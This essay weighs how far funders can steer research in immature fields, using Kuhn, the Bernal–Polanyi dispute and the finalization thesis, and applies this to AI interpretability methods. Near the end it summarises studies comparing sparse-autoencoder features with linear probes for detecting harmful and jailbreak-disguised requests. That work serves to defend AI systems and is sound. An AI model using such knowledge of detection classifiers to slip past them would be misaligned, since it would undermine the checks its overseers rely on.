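# How far policy can direct research in pre-paradigmatic fields such as interpretability

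## Directing research and unsettled fields

A funder or regulator steers research when it deliberately tries to change what scientists study, how they study it or which explanation they develop. Governments steer with grants and laws, while charities and companies mostly use money. Scientists were already arguing about the practice in the 1930s. Its merits are hardest to judge in a young field, where specialists have not agreed on what they are looking for.

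An agency that wants to fund interpretability, the research that tries to explain why an AI model produces the outputs it does, may get incompatible answers when it asks specialists what to fund, because they disagree about what an explanation of a model is. The agency still has to publish a call for grant proposals. It could ask for work on interpretability and leave the rest to the applicants. It could also require a particular method, or go further and name the result it wants, which would amount to picking the theory under which that result makes sense. A more precise call gives the agency more say over what it gets, but makes a wrong choice more damaging.

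Interpretability exists because engineers do not write a modern AI model's rules by hand. They adjust a very large set of numbers until the model performs well, and afterwards they can inspect every number without knowing why the model gave a particular answer. A doctor might want an explanation to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, an engineer might want one to repair a fault, and a regulator might want one as evidence that the fault exists. Researchers disagree about, among other things, whether one kind of explanation could serve all three. One branch of the field, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the internal computations behind a model's behaviour.

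Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. A capable system can pursue something else, for instance because its developers rewarded a measure that only roughly matched what they wanted. Alignment overlaps with interpretability, since researchers who could read a model's aims from its internal workings could check its alignment without relying on its behaviour. But people also want explanations of models for reasons unrelated to alignment, and much alignment research doesn't examine models' internal workings. An agency that funds interpretability in the hope of better-aligned systems is betting that the work will prove useful for alignment.

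### Kuhn's paradigms and the fields that lack them

The usual vocabulary for the agency's difficulty comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used the word paradigm for a scientific achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that is impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival ways of working and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. He meant a concrete piece of science, with its laws, applications and instruments, from which students learn which problems count and what a solution looks like.

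Normal science is the research that builds on such an achievement. Scientists measure the facts that the paradigm has shown to be revealing, compare its predictions with observation, and work out how it applies to cases it left vague. The measurement of the gravitational constant is an example. Newton's theory implied that two unit masses at unit distance attract each other with the same force everywhere, but he did not need to know the strength of that force to solve his own problems. For a century after the *Principia*, nobody had apparatus that could measure it. Cavendish did so in the 1790s, and later experimenters improved the figure. Kuhn argued that few people would have conceived of such work without a theory that defined the problem and guaranteed a stable answer. A patron could have commissioned the measurement and checked whether it had succeeded.

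Electrical research before Benjamin Franklin was pre-paradigmatic. It had no shared achievement, and its schools disagreed about basic concepts, methods and standards. Kuhn writes that in the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. One group took attraction and the production of electricity by friction as fundamental, explained repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had only recently discovered. Another held that attraction and repulsion were equally basic, and had as much trouble explaining conduction as the first group. A third started from conduction and described electricity as a fluid, but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Most of these researchers read one another's work, but they did not agree on which observations a theory must explain,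 so each school could treat its rivals' best evidence as a side issue.

The Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge, did much to end the stalemate. Several of the fluid theorists thought of bottling the fluid, and their efforts led to the jar in the 1740s, when at least two investigators developed it independently. Franklin's success in explaining the jar was the most effective argument for his theory, which became the paradigm even though it never quite accounted for the way two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Some time between 1740 and 1780, electricians began to take the foundations of their subject for granted and turned to narrower problems, using equipment they had designed for the purpose.

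If a patron in 1735 had invited proposals on electrical attraction, which one school considered central, he would have passed over the conduction work that led to the Leyden jar. He would have been lucky to back the fluid theory, since it explained attraction and repulsion less well than its competitors did. But this history doesn't support spreading attention evenly over every electrical effect. The jar came from people with a narrow and partly mistaken idea, and Kuhn doubted that anyone exploring at random would have found it. One school's commitment was productive here, but that doesn't settle whether a funder should commit a whole field in the same way, because doing so would leave no rival school that might turn out to be right.

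The useful test of whether a field is pre-paradigmatic is whether disagreement stops researchers from building on each other's work. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that electricity was two fluids instead of one, and electricians stayed divided over this for many years. But they soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both camps went on using Franklin's results, so their disagreement alone did not make the field pre-paradigmatic. The test is easier to apply in hindsight, since Kuhn admitted that fields seldom matured as suddenly as his sketch implied.

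A settled field is not always easier to direct. Kuhn described normal scientists as often intolerant of new theories and said they tend to overlook phenomena that do not fit their existing theory. A mature discipline may therefore not take up a funder's unfamiliar question. In the 1970s, however, a group at Starnberg in Germany argued that outside goals can guide a science's theories once those theories are mature, a view that became known as the finalization thesis.

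### Topic, method and theory

A call for proposals can influence which subject researchers take up, how they investigate it, or what explanation they develop. Mayntz and Schimank (1998), in *Linking Theory and Practice*, observed that deliberate steering extends beyond the choice of questions to methods and approaches, which in turn affect the answers researchers can obtain. There are well-known cases in which policy influenced some of these but not others, though funders tend to speak of directing "research" without distinguishing them.

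The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, succeeded in steering what scientists worked on. It put many physicists to work on one problem and produced the bomb, and Mayntz and Schimank note that advocates of a strong research policy later used it as an argument. But the programme drew on existing physics. Einstein's relation between mass and energy was about forty years old, and he had not been working towards a weapon when he found it.

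The best example of funding affecting method comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina, who studied scientists at work in their laboratories. She described a biological research group whose finances at a particular moment helped determine whether it used mice or rats. The choice significantly changed the group's results and the theoretical arguments it built on them, but not its topic. This was hardly deliberate steering, since there is no sign that anyone who controlled the money had a view about the animals or the theory. The case still suggests that a funder who prescribes a method may also be influencing the theory, in a direction that nobody has chosen.

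Soviet genetics is a clear example of a state trying to direct theory. Polanyi (1962) recalled in *The Republic of Science* that the Soviet state stopped research in the subject for twenty-five years. It suppressed one account of heredity and promoted another, but it could not make the favoured doctrine true. Polanyi's summary was that "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." The claim that science cannot be shaped is too strong if it covers the choice of research topics, as the bomb project shows, but it is much more plausible for theories.

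An agency that funds interpretability should therefore be careful about what it counts as success. If the number of interpretability projects rises, researchers may have moved into the topic, or applicants may have relabeled work they were already doing. The increase would not show whether the work was any closer to an explanation the agency could use.

Being specific has another drawback. People outside a science need to know what is possible before they can ask for something definite. Mayntz and Schimank point out that they learn this from scientists, so users' demands already reflect what researchers have offered them. This does little harm in a settled field, but in an unsettled one, the officials who draft a detailed call have probably borrowed the details from one of the schools.

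### Bernal and Polanyi on planning

The classic dispute over steering research took place in Britain between two laboratory scientists. J. D. Bernal was an Irish-born crystallographer and a communist, and Michael Polanyi was a professor of physical chemistry at Manchester who became a philosopher of science.

In *The Social Function of Science*, an essay that preceded his book of the same name, Bernal (1938) began with hunger, disease and war. He argued that some of these evils persisted only because of outdated political and economic systems. Others, including much disease, seemed impossible to remedy, but he thought a serious and well-funded scientific effort would probably overcome them. Denying money to such research was therefore only "one step removed from the starving of man". He expected science to develop fully in a planned socialist society, and Pielke (2014), in *In Retrospect*,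 quotes his judgment that the Soviet Union was the only state where science was fulfilling its proper function.

That verdict looks worse now than it did then, and it has made Bernal easy to caricature. Inside science he wanted "Not orders, but advice", and he expected research to bring unpredictable changes in technique. In 1949 The Spectator summarised his view as being that research must be planned to some degree centrally, but democratically. His practical programme could also be adopted without his politics. According to The New York Review of Books, by the mid-1950s most industrialized nations were adopting the administrative techniques he had foreseen, without first becoming socialist. Pielke found the same outlook in a 2011 report by Tom Coburn, a conservative Republican senator, who wanted the US National Science Foundation to concentrate on research that would improve lives and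 create jobs.

Polanyi thought the aim of guiding science towards social benefit "impossible and indeed nonsensical". He argued first that scientists who choose their own problems are already coordinated, because each adjusts to the results the others have published. People shelling peas side by side are not coordinated, since they would shell just as many in separate rooms. But scientists cut off from one another would soon exhaust the problems they had started with, and progress would stop.

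He then asked whether a central authority could do this better, and answered by considering how many helpers could finish a very large jigsaw puzzle quickly. If the organiser divides the pieces among the helpers and sends them away, few of any one helper's pieces will fit together. If each helper works alone with a full duplicate set, the team does little better than its best member. Letting them all assemble one puzzle in sight of each other works, because whenever someone places a piece, the rest can look for the next step it makes possible. A director who told each helper what to do would, he argued, reduce the group's effectiveness to that of a single mind. Because nobody knows the finished picture, the helpers can only proceed step by step, and they go fastest when the person most competent to take each step decides on it.

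Someone still has to allocate salaries and equipment, and Polanyi relied on what he called scientific opinion to guide this. No scientist can judge more than a small part of science, but each can judge the work of neighbours, whose competence overlaps with that of their own neighbours, and so on across all disciplines. These overlaps allow scientists to reach common standards of plausibility, value and originality. Polanyi thought funders should use those standards to direct money to the "growing points" of science, which they can recognise by the rising number of distinguished people working there. Fehér summarises the resulting policy as one in which the state pays for science as a whole and leaves its direction to scientific opinion.

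The last step in Polanyi's argument is that scientific advances are unpredictable and their practical benefits doubly so. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were on a BBC panel that was asked about the technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. If they could not foresee this application months ahead, Einstein could hardly have aimed at it four decades earlier, when a dozen or more major discoveries still had to be made.

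Polanyi also took part in what he regarded as a test. In 1945 the University Grants Committee, which distributed public money to British universities, asked the Royal Society for lists of neglected subjects that deserved preference. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. The original proposer called the committees' reports "rather disappointing". After a year the Society sent the universities a letter with seven recommendations for new schools of research, and the one for analytical chemistry never reached Polanyi in Manchester. He took the episode as proof that a central authority cannot improve on the spontaneous growth of science. But by his account the recommendations were sent as advice, and he mentions no money tied to them, so the universities' ignoring them is weak evidence of how researchers respond to grants.

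The best reply to Polanyi is that governments cannot avoid planning science, even if his mechanism works as he describes. *Science Policy and Its Myths* cites the American science adviser Harvey Brooks, who considered the question of whether science can be planned purely rhetorical because it is already planned, if only implicitly and largely as a by-product of other decisions. A government that pays for laboratories has to decide how many to fund and of what kind. Leaving that decision to scientific opinion is also a policy, and it favours subjects that already have eminent scientists. Polanyi's rule for spotting growing points works against any subject that lacks distinguished scientists because nobody has yet paid for posts in it. He accepted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work, but thought the risk worth taking to keep out cranks.

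Polanyi's argument is also narrower than its rhetoric suggests. He set aside the "vast amount" of work in industrial and government laboratories, and allowed that in emergencies scientists willingly turn to public tasks. Fehér notes that he drew a sharp line between pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, and applied science, which serves practical purposes. Interpretability is hard to place on either side of that line, since many people want to use its explanations. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but thinks his main conclusions need moderating, which seems right.

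An unsettled field faces a deeper difficulty, because the helpers with the jigsaw can adjust to one another only if they can all see when a piece fits. Polanyi's example of scientific opinion at work relies on the same shared ability to judge. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving up enormous energies to a metal wire. Physicists could find no fault in the experiments but disbelieved and ignored them, and Polanyi judged that they missed nothing by doing so. They could safely dismiss the result because they shared a well-tested picture of what atoms do. The electricians of 1735 had no such picture, so a school that treated repulsion as a secondary effect was making the same kind of judgement with far less to support it.

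So mutual adjustment is least reliable in the fields where funders most want guidance. This weakens the case for simply deferring to expert consensus, because a specialist panel's ranking of proposals in such a field may reflect little more than which schools had seats on the panel. But it doesn't prove Bernal right, because the agency can't foresee how the field will turn out either, and the experts it would consult disagree with one another.

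## Whether a field must be mature before outsiders can direct it

Polanyi and Bernal argued about science in general, but a patron of physics in 1930 faced very different decisions from a patron of electricity in 1735. The finalization thesis builds on that difference by tying outside guidance to the maturity of a science's theories. The Starnberg researchers Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn proposed it in the early 1970s and took the name from the Latin *finis*, which can mean an end or a purpose.

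The three worked at a Max Planck institute that opened in 1970 under the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker to study living conditions in the scientific and technical world. A seminar talk by Seng (2014), *Die Finalisierungsthese der Starnberger Wissenschaftsphilosophen*, traces the thesis to a project there called "Alternatives in Science". The group used "alternative" to mean any direction a science could take without breaking its own rules of research. They described the past development of science as Darwinian and thought conscious planning had become possible and even necessary.

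In 1973 Böhme and his colleagues defined finalization as the transition to a science in which economic, social or political purposes become the guidelines for developing theory. They distinguished this from applying a theory, which leaves it unchanged, as when an engineer uses Newton's mechanics to calculate the load on a bridge. They thought a science can reach a point where scientists could develop several sound theories and have no scientific reason to start with any particular one. A practical purpose can then help decide which theory they build. This was a bold claim after the Soviet experience with genetics, but the group did not think a ministry could decide whether a theory was true.

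### What decides the next problem

The group divided a discipline's development into three phases, which differ in where researchers get their next problem. In the explorative phase, no theory is strong enough to organise the field, so nothing within it determines which problems matter or what order to take them in. Researchers experiment on whatever seems challenging, classify what they find and propose competing theories. Their next problem can come from a practical need as easily as from a curious observation.

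The usual examples of pre-paradigmatic fields are chemistry before Lavoisier and Dalton, electrodynamics before Maxwell, and genetics before the double helix. These examples set a high standard for maturity. Kuhn thought that students of electricity had a paradigm by 1780, more than eighty years before Maxwell's equations, and geneticists were mapping genes on chromosomes by methods they all accepted decades before the double helix. This standard and Kuhn's could easily give different answers about the same field's maturity.

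In the paradigmatic phase, researchers take their next problem from the theory. Newton's followers calculated the return of Halley's comet because his theory implied that they could. An outside goal then competes with an agenda that researchers have good reason to follow. A funder can pay for that agenda and perhaps speed it up, but telling researchers to do something more useful takes them away from the theory while it is making progress. According to Mayntz and Schimank, the group largely agreed with the defenders of scientific autonomy about this phase.

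The paradigmatic phase ends when a discipline has what the group called a closed theory. *Finalization in science* (Krohn, Schäfer and colleagues, 1983), the group's collected essays in English, describes this as a theory that small changes can no longer improve, so any real improvement would mean changing its whole structure. The idea came from Werner Heisenberg, who had taught Weizsäcker. Heisenberg's usual example was Newton's mechanics. Einstein replaced its framework rather than adjusting individual laws, and engineers kept using Newton's laws to design bridges.

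A discipline enters the post-paradigmatic phase when its theory is closed. It still has plenty to do, but it no longer has its own reasons for doing one thing before another. Mayntz and Schimank report the group's conclusion that scientists then need outside demand to choose among paths that are equally possible and interesting to them. Practical needs can then determine the priorities of theoretical work without damaging the theory.

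The group argued that this differs from applied science because a fundamental theory can be valid for an object and still be useless for dealing with it. Seng reports their view that specialists usually cannot derive a subfield's theory from the parent discipline by logic. Specialists have to connect the two through approximations, and they need a concrete problem to tell which approximations are worth making.

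Fluid mechanics is one of the group's examples. By 1845 Navier and Stokes had written down equations for the flow of a viscous fluid, but nobody could solve them for air moving past a wing. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl proposed that friction matters mostly in a thin layer next to the surface, so one can treat the fluid outside that layer as frictionless. His boundary-layer theory made it possible to estimate drag. It was consistent with the older equations but added a new physical picture. That picture is useful for studying fast flow past solid bodies, but someone studying water seeping slowly through sand would need a different one.

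### Agricultural chemistry

Krohn and Schäfer chose agricultural chemistry as their example of a finalized science. Their account begins in the early nineteenth century, when many Europeans feared that harvests would not keep up with population growth. The prevailing humus theory held that plants live on decayed organic matter in the soil. In 1840 Justus von Liebig, a leading organic chemist, argued that plants take their carbon from the air and need minerals such as potassium and phosphorus from the ground. Each harvest removes some of those minerals, so a farmer who sells the crop without replacing them will eventually exhaust the soil.

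Krohn and colleagues argue that the paradigm of the new science consists of "cycles of reproduction" and their "constructive variation". Nutrients pass from the soil into crops, then into animals and people, and under traditional farming much of this material returns to the soil as manure. Sending crops to a distant city breaks the cycle, and a chemist can design a substitute, such as a manufactured fertiliser that replaces the lost nutrients.

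Here the purpose is part of the theory. A chemist with no interest in food could analyse soil, leaves and dung, but would have little reason to study whether the nutrients a farm loses each year are replaced. That balance became the thing to explain because people wanted lasting harvests. But whether a given mineral made wheat grow did not depend on anyone's wishes. This is a convincing example of the kind of steering the group had in mind.

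Liebig's agricultural chemistry is less convincing as evidence that the parent theory had to be complete. Chemists in 1840 could measure the elements in a sample well, but they disagreed about atomic weights, and some wrote the formula of water as HO. They began to settle the dispute only after a congress at Karlsruhe in 1860. Liebig's own theory also went wrong in practice. He had his patent fertiliser made to dissolve poorly so that rain would not wash it away, but crops could not take it up. He also believed that wheat got enough nitrogen from the air, but John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert showed in field trials at Rothamsted, in England, that it did not.

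Liebig had a part of chemistry that worked reliably for the task, and farms where other people could test his claims. These conditions are less demanding than a closed theory, so a funder is more likely to find them.

### Outside problems in a field without a theory

Accounts of the thesis seem to disagree about the explorative phase, which matters most to an agency whose field has no agreed theory. In Seng's summary, a science in this phase is still open in its choice of questions. Outside problems also attract young fields because they bring posts and money. But Mayntz and Schimank write that the group considered outside influence harmful in the first phase as well as the second, and that it paid special attention to cases in which scientists or outsiders became preoccupied with possible applications too early.

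The 1973 definition of finalization removes most of the conflict. It says that outside purposes guide the development of theory, and a field in the explorative phase has no common theory to guide. Outsiders can still give such a field problems to work on. Mayntz and Schimank describe harm to the field's consolidation, which is its progress toward a theory that most of its members can use. A brewer does no such harm by asking why some batches turn sour, but might by paying only for a cure by next season, because researchers would try one remedy after another and have little time to find out what fermentation is.

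Fermentation was another of the group's cases, and Böhme compared it with fluid mechanics in the essay "Autonomization and Finalization". Louis Pasteur took up the subject in the 1850s when a distiller in Lille was having trouble making alcohol from beets. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast could ferment sugar without living cells, and fermentation became a central topic in biochemistry, a new science with its own questions. Industry supplied the original problem but did not set the theory's later agenda. So a field can begin with an outsider's question and later become more independent, which is the reverse of what happened in fluid mechanics.

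Some conflict remains because the choice of problems is never fully separate from the choice of theory, as the Leyden jar showed. If every patron asks for work on the same problem, a field may consolidate around a worse theory even if no one prescribed it. Problems set by outsiders are therefore safer for a young field when they come from several sources, or when researchers can drop unproductive ones.

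The group also looked at cancer, where a government's goal is obvious and the science is uneven. In his study, Rainer Hohlfeld distinguished approaches based on mature theories (such as the chemical theories of how tumours start), current work in cell and developmental biology, and purely empirical clinical research. He found that the outside goal and the scientists' own question coincided in at least one area, the study of teratomas. These tumours can contain many kinds of tissue, so a biologist who studies them may learn about both cancer and how an embryo's cells become different from each other. A funder can pay for such work without making researchers choose between its goal and theirs. Cancer research also shows that parts of a field can differ in maturity, so a single grade for the whole field can be misleading.

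In their 1973 paper, Böhme and his colleagues named two routes to finalization besides maturity. Some sciences, they thought, were partly giving up the demand for causal explanation and moving to functional accounts, and psychology was their example. Others had to combine ecological approaches with their traditional analytical ones. A young field can take the functional route, but this means asking for less explanation. An agency could ask interpretability researchers for a tool that predicts when a model will fail, without requiring them to explain why, and it might get one sooner.

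Seng describes a further correction. Read strictly, the phases leave a discipline either closed to outside goals or finished in principle. The group came to accept a case in between, in which scientists work toward a fundamental theory while also solving externally defined problems. They also granted that outside purposes often give rise to theoretical questions. These concessions make the thesis more believable but much less definite. It now claims only that the less theory a field has, the less an outsider can specify in advance without guessing.

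### Completed theories and political control

The philosophical objections focused on the idea of a closed theory. If "closed" means correct everywhere, Newton's mechanics is not closed, since it fails near the speed of light. If it means correct wherever the theory's concepts fit, Newton's mechanics is closed, but so are many more modest theories, and closure no longer marks a special stage in a science's development. By 1982 critics were arguing that the group had not established an interesting kind of completed theory, or any internal condition that a science must meet before outsiders can direct it.

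The group defended itself by pointing to theories that stay in use. People still design bridges with Newton's mechanics, and the 1983 book treats this continuing validity as something that needs explaining. The defence works if calling a theory "closed" means only that it is finished for certain purposes and over a certain range, even if someone might later overturn it. But the critics were right that this is a judgement about use and cannot support a general law of scientific development. On this reading, "post-paradigmatic" describes a theory's adequacy for a particular task rather than a period in a discipline's history.

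Many Germans took the debate seriously, although the economist Manfred Tietzel called it much ado about nothing in a 1978 essay that Seng cites. The argument ran from 1976 to 1982, in newspapers as well as journals, and was often bitter. The organisers of a Munich congress on "endangered science" did not invite the Starnberg group, whose work was among the subjects under attack. Opponents feared that the thesis would subordinate the free search for truth to whatever the powerful considered socially relevant. Some linked it to Bernal's Marxism, and through that to Lysenko, the agronomist behind the official Soviet doctrine of heredity.

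The comparison with Lysenko was unfair, because the Starnberg group had not proposed that politics should decide whether results were valid. On Mayntz and Schimank's account, the group's thesis implied that the Soviet authorities should not have intervened in genetics, because the field had no closed theory in the 1930s. Bernal had not made a closed theory a condition for planning research.

In its published reply, the group accused its critics of imposing three prohibitions, including one against even studying how science was becoming more goal-oriented. The group also distinguished two kinds of autonomy that its critics had conflated. Research can be basic in content, meaning that it produces new theory, even when people outside science choose its purpose. The group thought that critics who assumed basic research must also be socially independent were mistaking a historical coincidence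 for a necessity.

But the reply leaves some of the critics' concerns unanswered. The 1973 paper's hope for "a growing coincidence of theoretical aims and social norms" leaves open whose norms those would be. The thesis also gives a government that wants to direct a science a motive to declare it mature. The group had criteria for assessing maturity, but someone would have to apply them, and neither the ministry nor the scientists whose independence is at stake would be neutral.

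### Evidence from later studies

The group and its collaborators did try to find out how policy works in practice. In *The Political Direction of Scientific Development*, van den Daele, Krohn and Weingart (1977) compared how controllable seven fields were, using studies of science policy in biotechnology, cancer, computer science, education, the environment, heavy ions and plasma physics. This design was better than picking single episodes from history, because the fields differed in their theories but belonged to roughly the same period. They began by conceding that several decades of discussion about directing science had produced useful distinctions but no convincing conclusions.

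Mayntz and Schimank judge that such empirical studies supported the thesis's basic insights but also modified it so heavily that its originally clear design became diffuse. They write that after these studies nobody could deny that outside influence on research agendas and concepts exists, at least in certain phases, and that it is not always harmful. They fault the studies for treating institutions only in passing and so giving no systematic account of how users' demands reach researchers. This gap is serious for an agency because two fields at the same stage may respond quite differently to the same call if one depends on project grants and the other has secure university posts.

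Meanwhile, sociologists were undermining the distinction between inside and outside that the phases depend on. Knorr-Cetina, whose laboratory studies produced the case of the mice and the rats, also examined grant proposals. She found that they went through many stages of revision, in which scientists and funding agencies negotiated what the problem was and how to turn it into research. If that is typical, outside goals enter a science in every phase, and it is a mistake to look for the moment when they first become admissible. One can still ask how much of the research a particular demand fixes in advance.

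Niiniluoto (1984), in *Finalization, applied science, and science policy*, used the thesis to ask the broader question of whether philosophers' models of scientific change can help anyone make science policy at all. There is reason for modesty about this, because one member of the Starnberg group admitted that the study of science was itself still in its early stages and had no paradigm. By the group's own reasoning, such a field is an unreliable basis for practical instructions.

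Scholars returned to the subject at a Bielefeld symposium in October 1996, *Revisiting the Theory of Finalization in Science* (1997). By then, governments had taken up the idea of strategic research (roughly, basic research funded in the expectation of later uses), and politicians had become readier to accept parts of the thesis. Böhme himself had moved some way from it, and Czerniak (2013), in *Gernota Böhmego idea końca ery baconiańskiej*, finds that his later work significantly revised many of its assumptions. Böhme came to question the expectation, which goes back to Francis Bacon, that scientific progress will bring general welfare, and he listed the social harms of modern science. His doubts concerned the goals of science more than its phases of development, since people may direct a mature science badly even if it is easy to direct.

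No study has yet decisively tested the central claim that policy can shape theory more safely in some phases of a field than in others. Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, reviewed research on how governance affects the content of science and concluded that little is known. Most studies examine either the policy or the research, and few trace the link between them. Forty years after the seven-field comparison, the finalization debate offers a programme director sensible questions but no measured relationship between a field's maturity and successful steering.

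### Questions for a programme director

The most basic question is whether the field has an agreed list of problems. To find out, a director can ask several groups separately which five results would do most to advance the subject, and compare the answers. Asking separately is important because assessors may favour their own scientific perspective, a tendency ("cognitive cronyism") that Travis and Collins observed in a study of peer review cited by Gläser and Laudel. The director should also check what each group means by its answers, since two groups can both write "explain repulsion" and mean different things.

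Agreement about problems is of limited use without an agreed standard of success. The easiest way to check for one is to ask a school's rivals whether finished work that the school regards as a solution has closed the problem. The rivals may dislike the method and still accept the result, as both camps in the dispute over one or two electric fluids accepted Franklin's result. If they reply that the work answers the wrong question, a funder who pays for "solutions" will be paying for what one school counts as a solution.

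The hardest test of a field's maturity is whether one of its theories can predict results in new cases, since almost any theory fits the examples its supporters built it from. A director can pick a case that nobody has studied, ask rival groups to write down their predictions, and then pay for the experiment. The Rothamsted trials did something like this for Liebig's theory, and they were useful because they showed where it held and where it did not. The tests only need to cover the cases relevant to the outside goal. A theory of plant nutrition that works for wheat is mature enough for a programme on wheat, even if it fails for orchids.

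If all three answers are no, the director can reasonably name a practical problem and fund work on it, but should leave the method and the explanation to applicants and not demand early applications. Where researchers share problems and standards but are still building the theory, work that the field already wants to do will probably serve the outside goal best, as with the teratoma. Where a theory already predicts well over the relevant range, the director can be much more specific and commission new theory for a purpose. Many fields will give mixed answers, and a director may have to sort a programme into parts, as Hohlfeld did with cancer.

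Funders may still be tempted to judge a field mature because they have plans for it. The simplest precaution is to collect the answers about the field's maturity before drafting the call for proposals and to publish them with it, so that schools of thought that lose funding can dispute the assessment.

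## Whether interpretability's theories are still competing

An agency that put these questions to interpretability researchers in late 2026 would get mixed answers. The researchers share tools, data and a long list of open problems, but they disagree about what would count as solving one. Their theories have predicted some new results correctly and others incorrectly. The field is still pre-paradigmatic, although parts of it are much better established than others.

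Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the field into three threads. Attribution researchers take a trained model and ask which parts of an input led to its answer. Mechanistic researchers look for the computations that turn the input into the answer, and others design models to be understandable from the start.

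### Three ideas of an explanation

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. An attribution method gives every entry on the form a share of the responsibility. This is easy if the model multiplies each entry by a fixed weight and adds up the results, because each entry's share is then its own term in the sum. A neural network is not a simple sum, so attribution methods need some other way to divide the credit. A well-known one, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral input x′, such as a blank form, and moves in small steps to the real input x. At each step it measures how fast the output F changes with entry i, and it gives that entry the credit

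A(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × average of ∂F/∂x(i) along the path.

The credits add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the two outputs. But they depend on the neutral input, which the researcher has to choose. If the path starts from a black image, black pixels get no credit, even in a picture of a black cat.

Attribution treats an explanation as a division of credit among inputs. It would count against a method if deleting the inputs with the most credit changed the output no more than deleting random ones, or if scrambling the model's weights left the credits unchanged. Even a perfect division of credit would not show how the model got from the inputs to the output.

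Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply that missing part. At each layer, a language model represents every word of a text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Many of these numbers respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for features, which are directions in the space of activations. For example, a weighted sum of many activations might rise when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

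A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these nearly perpendicular directions to store many more features than they have dimensions. The features interfere with one another slightly, but this does little harm as long as only a few are active at once.

If the hypothesis is right, a sparse autoencoder might recover the features. It turns the activations x into a much longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

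f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic version, training adjusts the weights to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σf(i). The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many components, and λ sets the balance between them. Each component has its own direction, which is a column of W₂. Researchers name a component by reading the texts that activate it most.

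Researchers then try to connect features or other parts of the network into circuits that carry out a particular behaviour. For example, a model given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit for this behaviour, researchers replace the activity of everything outside it with average values and check whether the model still produces "Mary".

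On the mechanistic view, an explanation describes the steps between input and answer. The case for a set of features would be weaker if random directions did just as well, or if a second training run produced different features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this instability between runs among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. A proposed circuit would fail if it worked only on the sentences researchers used to find it.

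Some researchers build models that are readable from the start, so that the model itself is the explanation and doesn't have to be decoded after training. They may force most of a network's connections to zero during training, so that each remaining part interacts with few others. Or they may make the model first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and base its answer only on those. This approach would lose much of its appeal if readable models always performed far worse than ordinary ones given the same compute, or if the named concepts also encoded information not covered by their names.

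These approaches are only partly rivals, since a division of credit and a circuit could both correctly explain the same loan decision. Their proponents compete for money and disagree over which kind of explanation a doctor or regulator needs. The closest parallel to the early electricians' quarrels is within mechanistic interpretability, where researchers disagree about whether the features they extract are really the model's own.

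### What sparse autoencoders have to prove

By mid-2024 researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters. They mostly judged an autoencoder by how well it reconstructed activations with a given number of active components. This standard was internal to the method, and nobody knew how good a reconstruction had to be before researchers could learn anything about the model from it.

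The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had released its own collection of sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team published the results of testing them on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. These included requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. The team compared classifiers built from a few of an autoencoder's features with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

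The autoencoder did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected it to do better, because a classifier that relied on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidents of the training data. The linear probe scored 0.999 on these prompts, where 1 means always ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. About twenty features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder was also losing relevant information. A linear probe that worked from its reconstruction scored almost the same as the original probe on familiar prompts but about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones.

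The autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of its best features for separating the two kinds of prompt seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team cleaned the data before making the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues said afterwards that they were no longer sure even a perfect sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe at this task, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They would not have changed course because of this experiment alone. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had run a similar comparison on many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found that the autoencoders rarely did better. Simpler methods also helped them spot bad data just as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work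 on SAE probing*, they described being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare against. Two of the five authors on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* had also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two results are not fully independent. Still, together with negative findings from other groups, these results led DeepMind's team to make sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

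A language model's true features are unknown, so nobody can check directly whether a sparse autoencoder has found them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data made from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may have a different structure, but a method that misses most of the features in a test with known answers needs strong evidence from other sources that it works.

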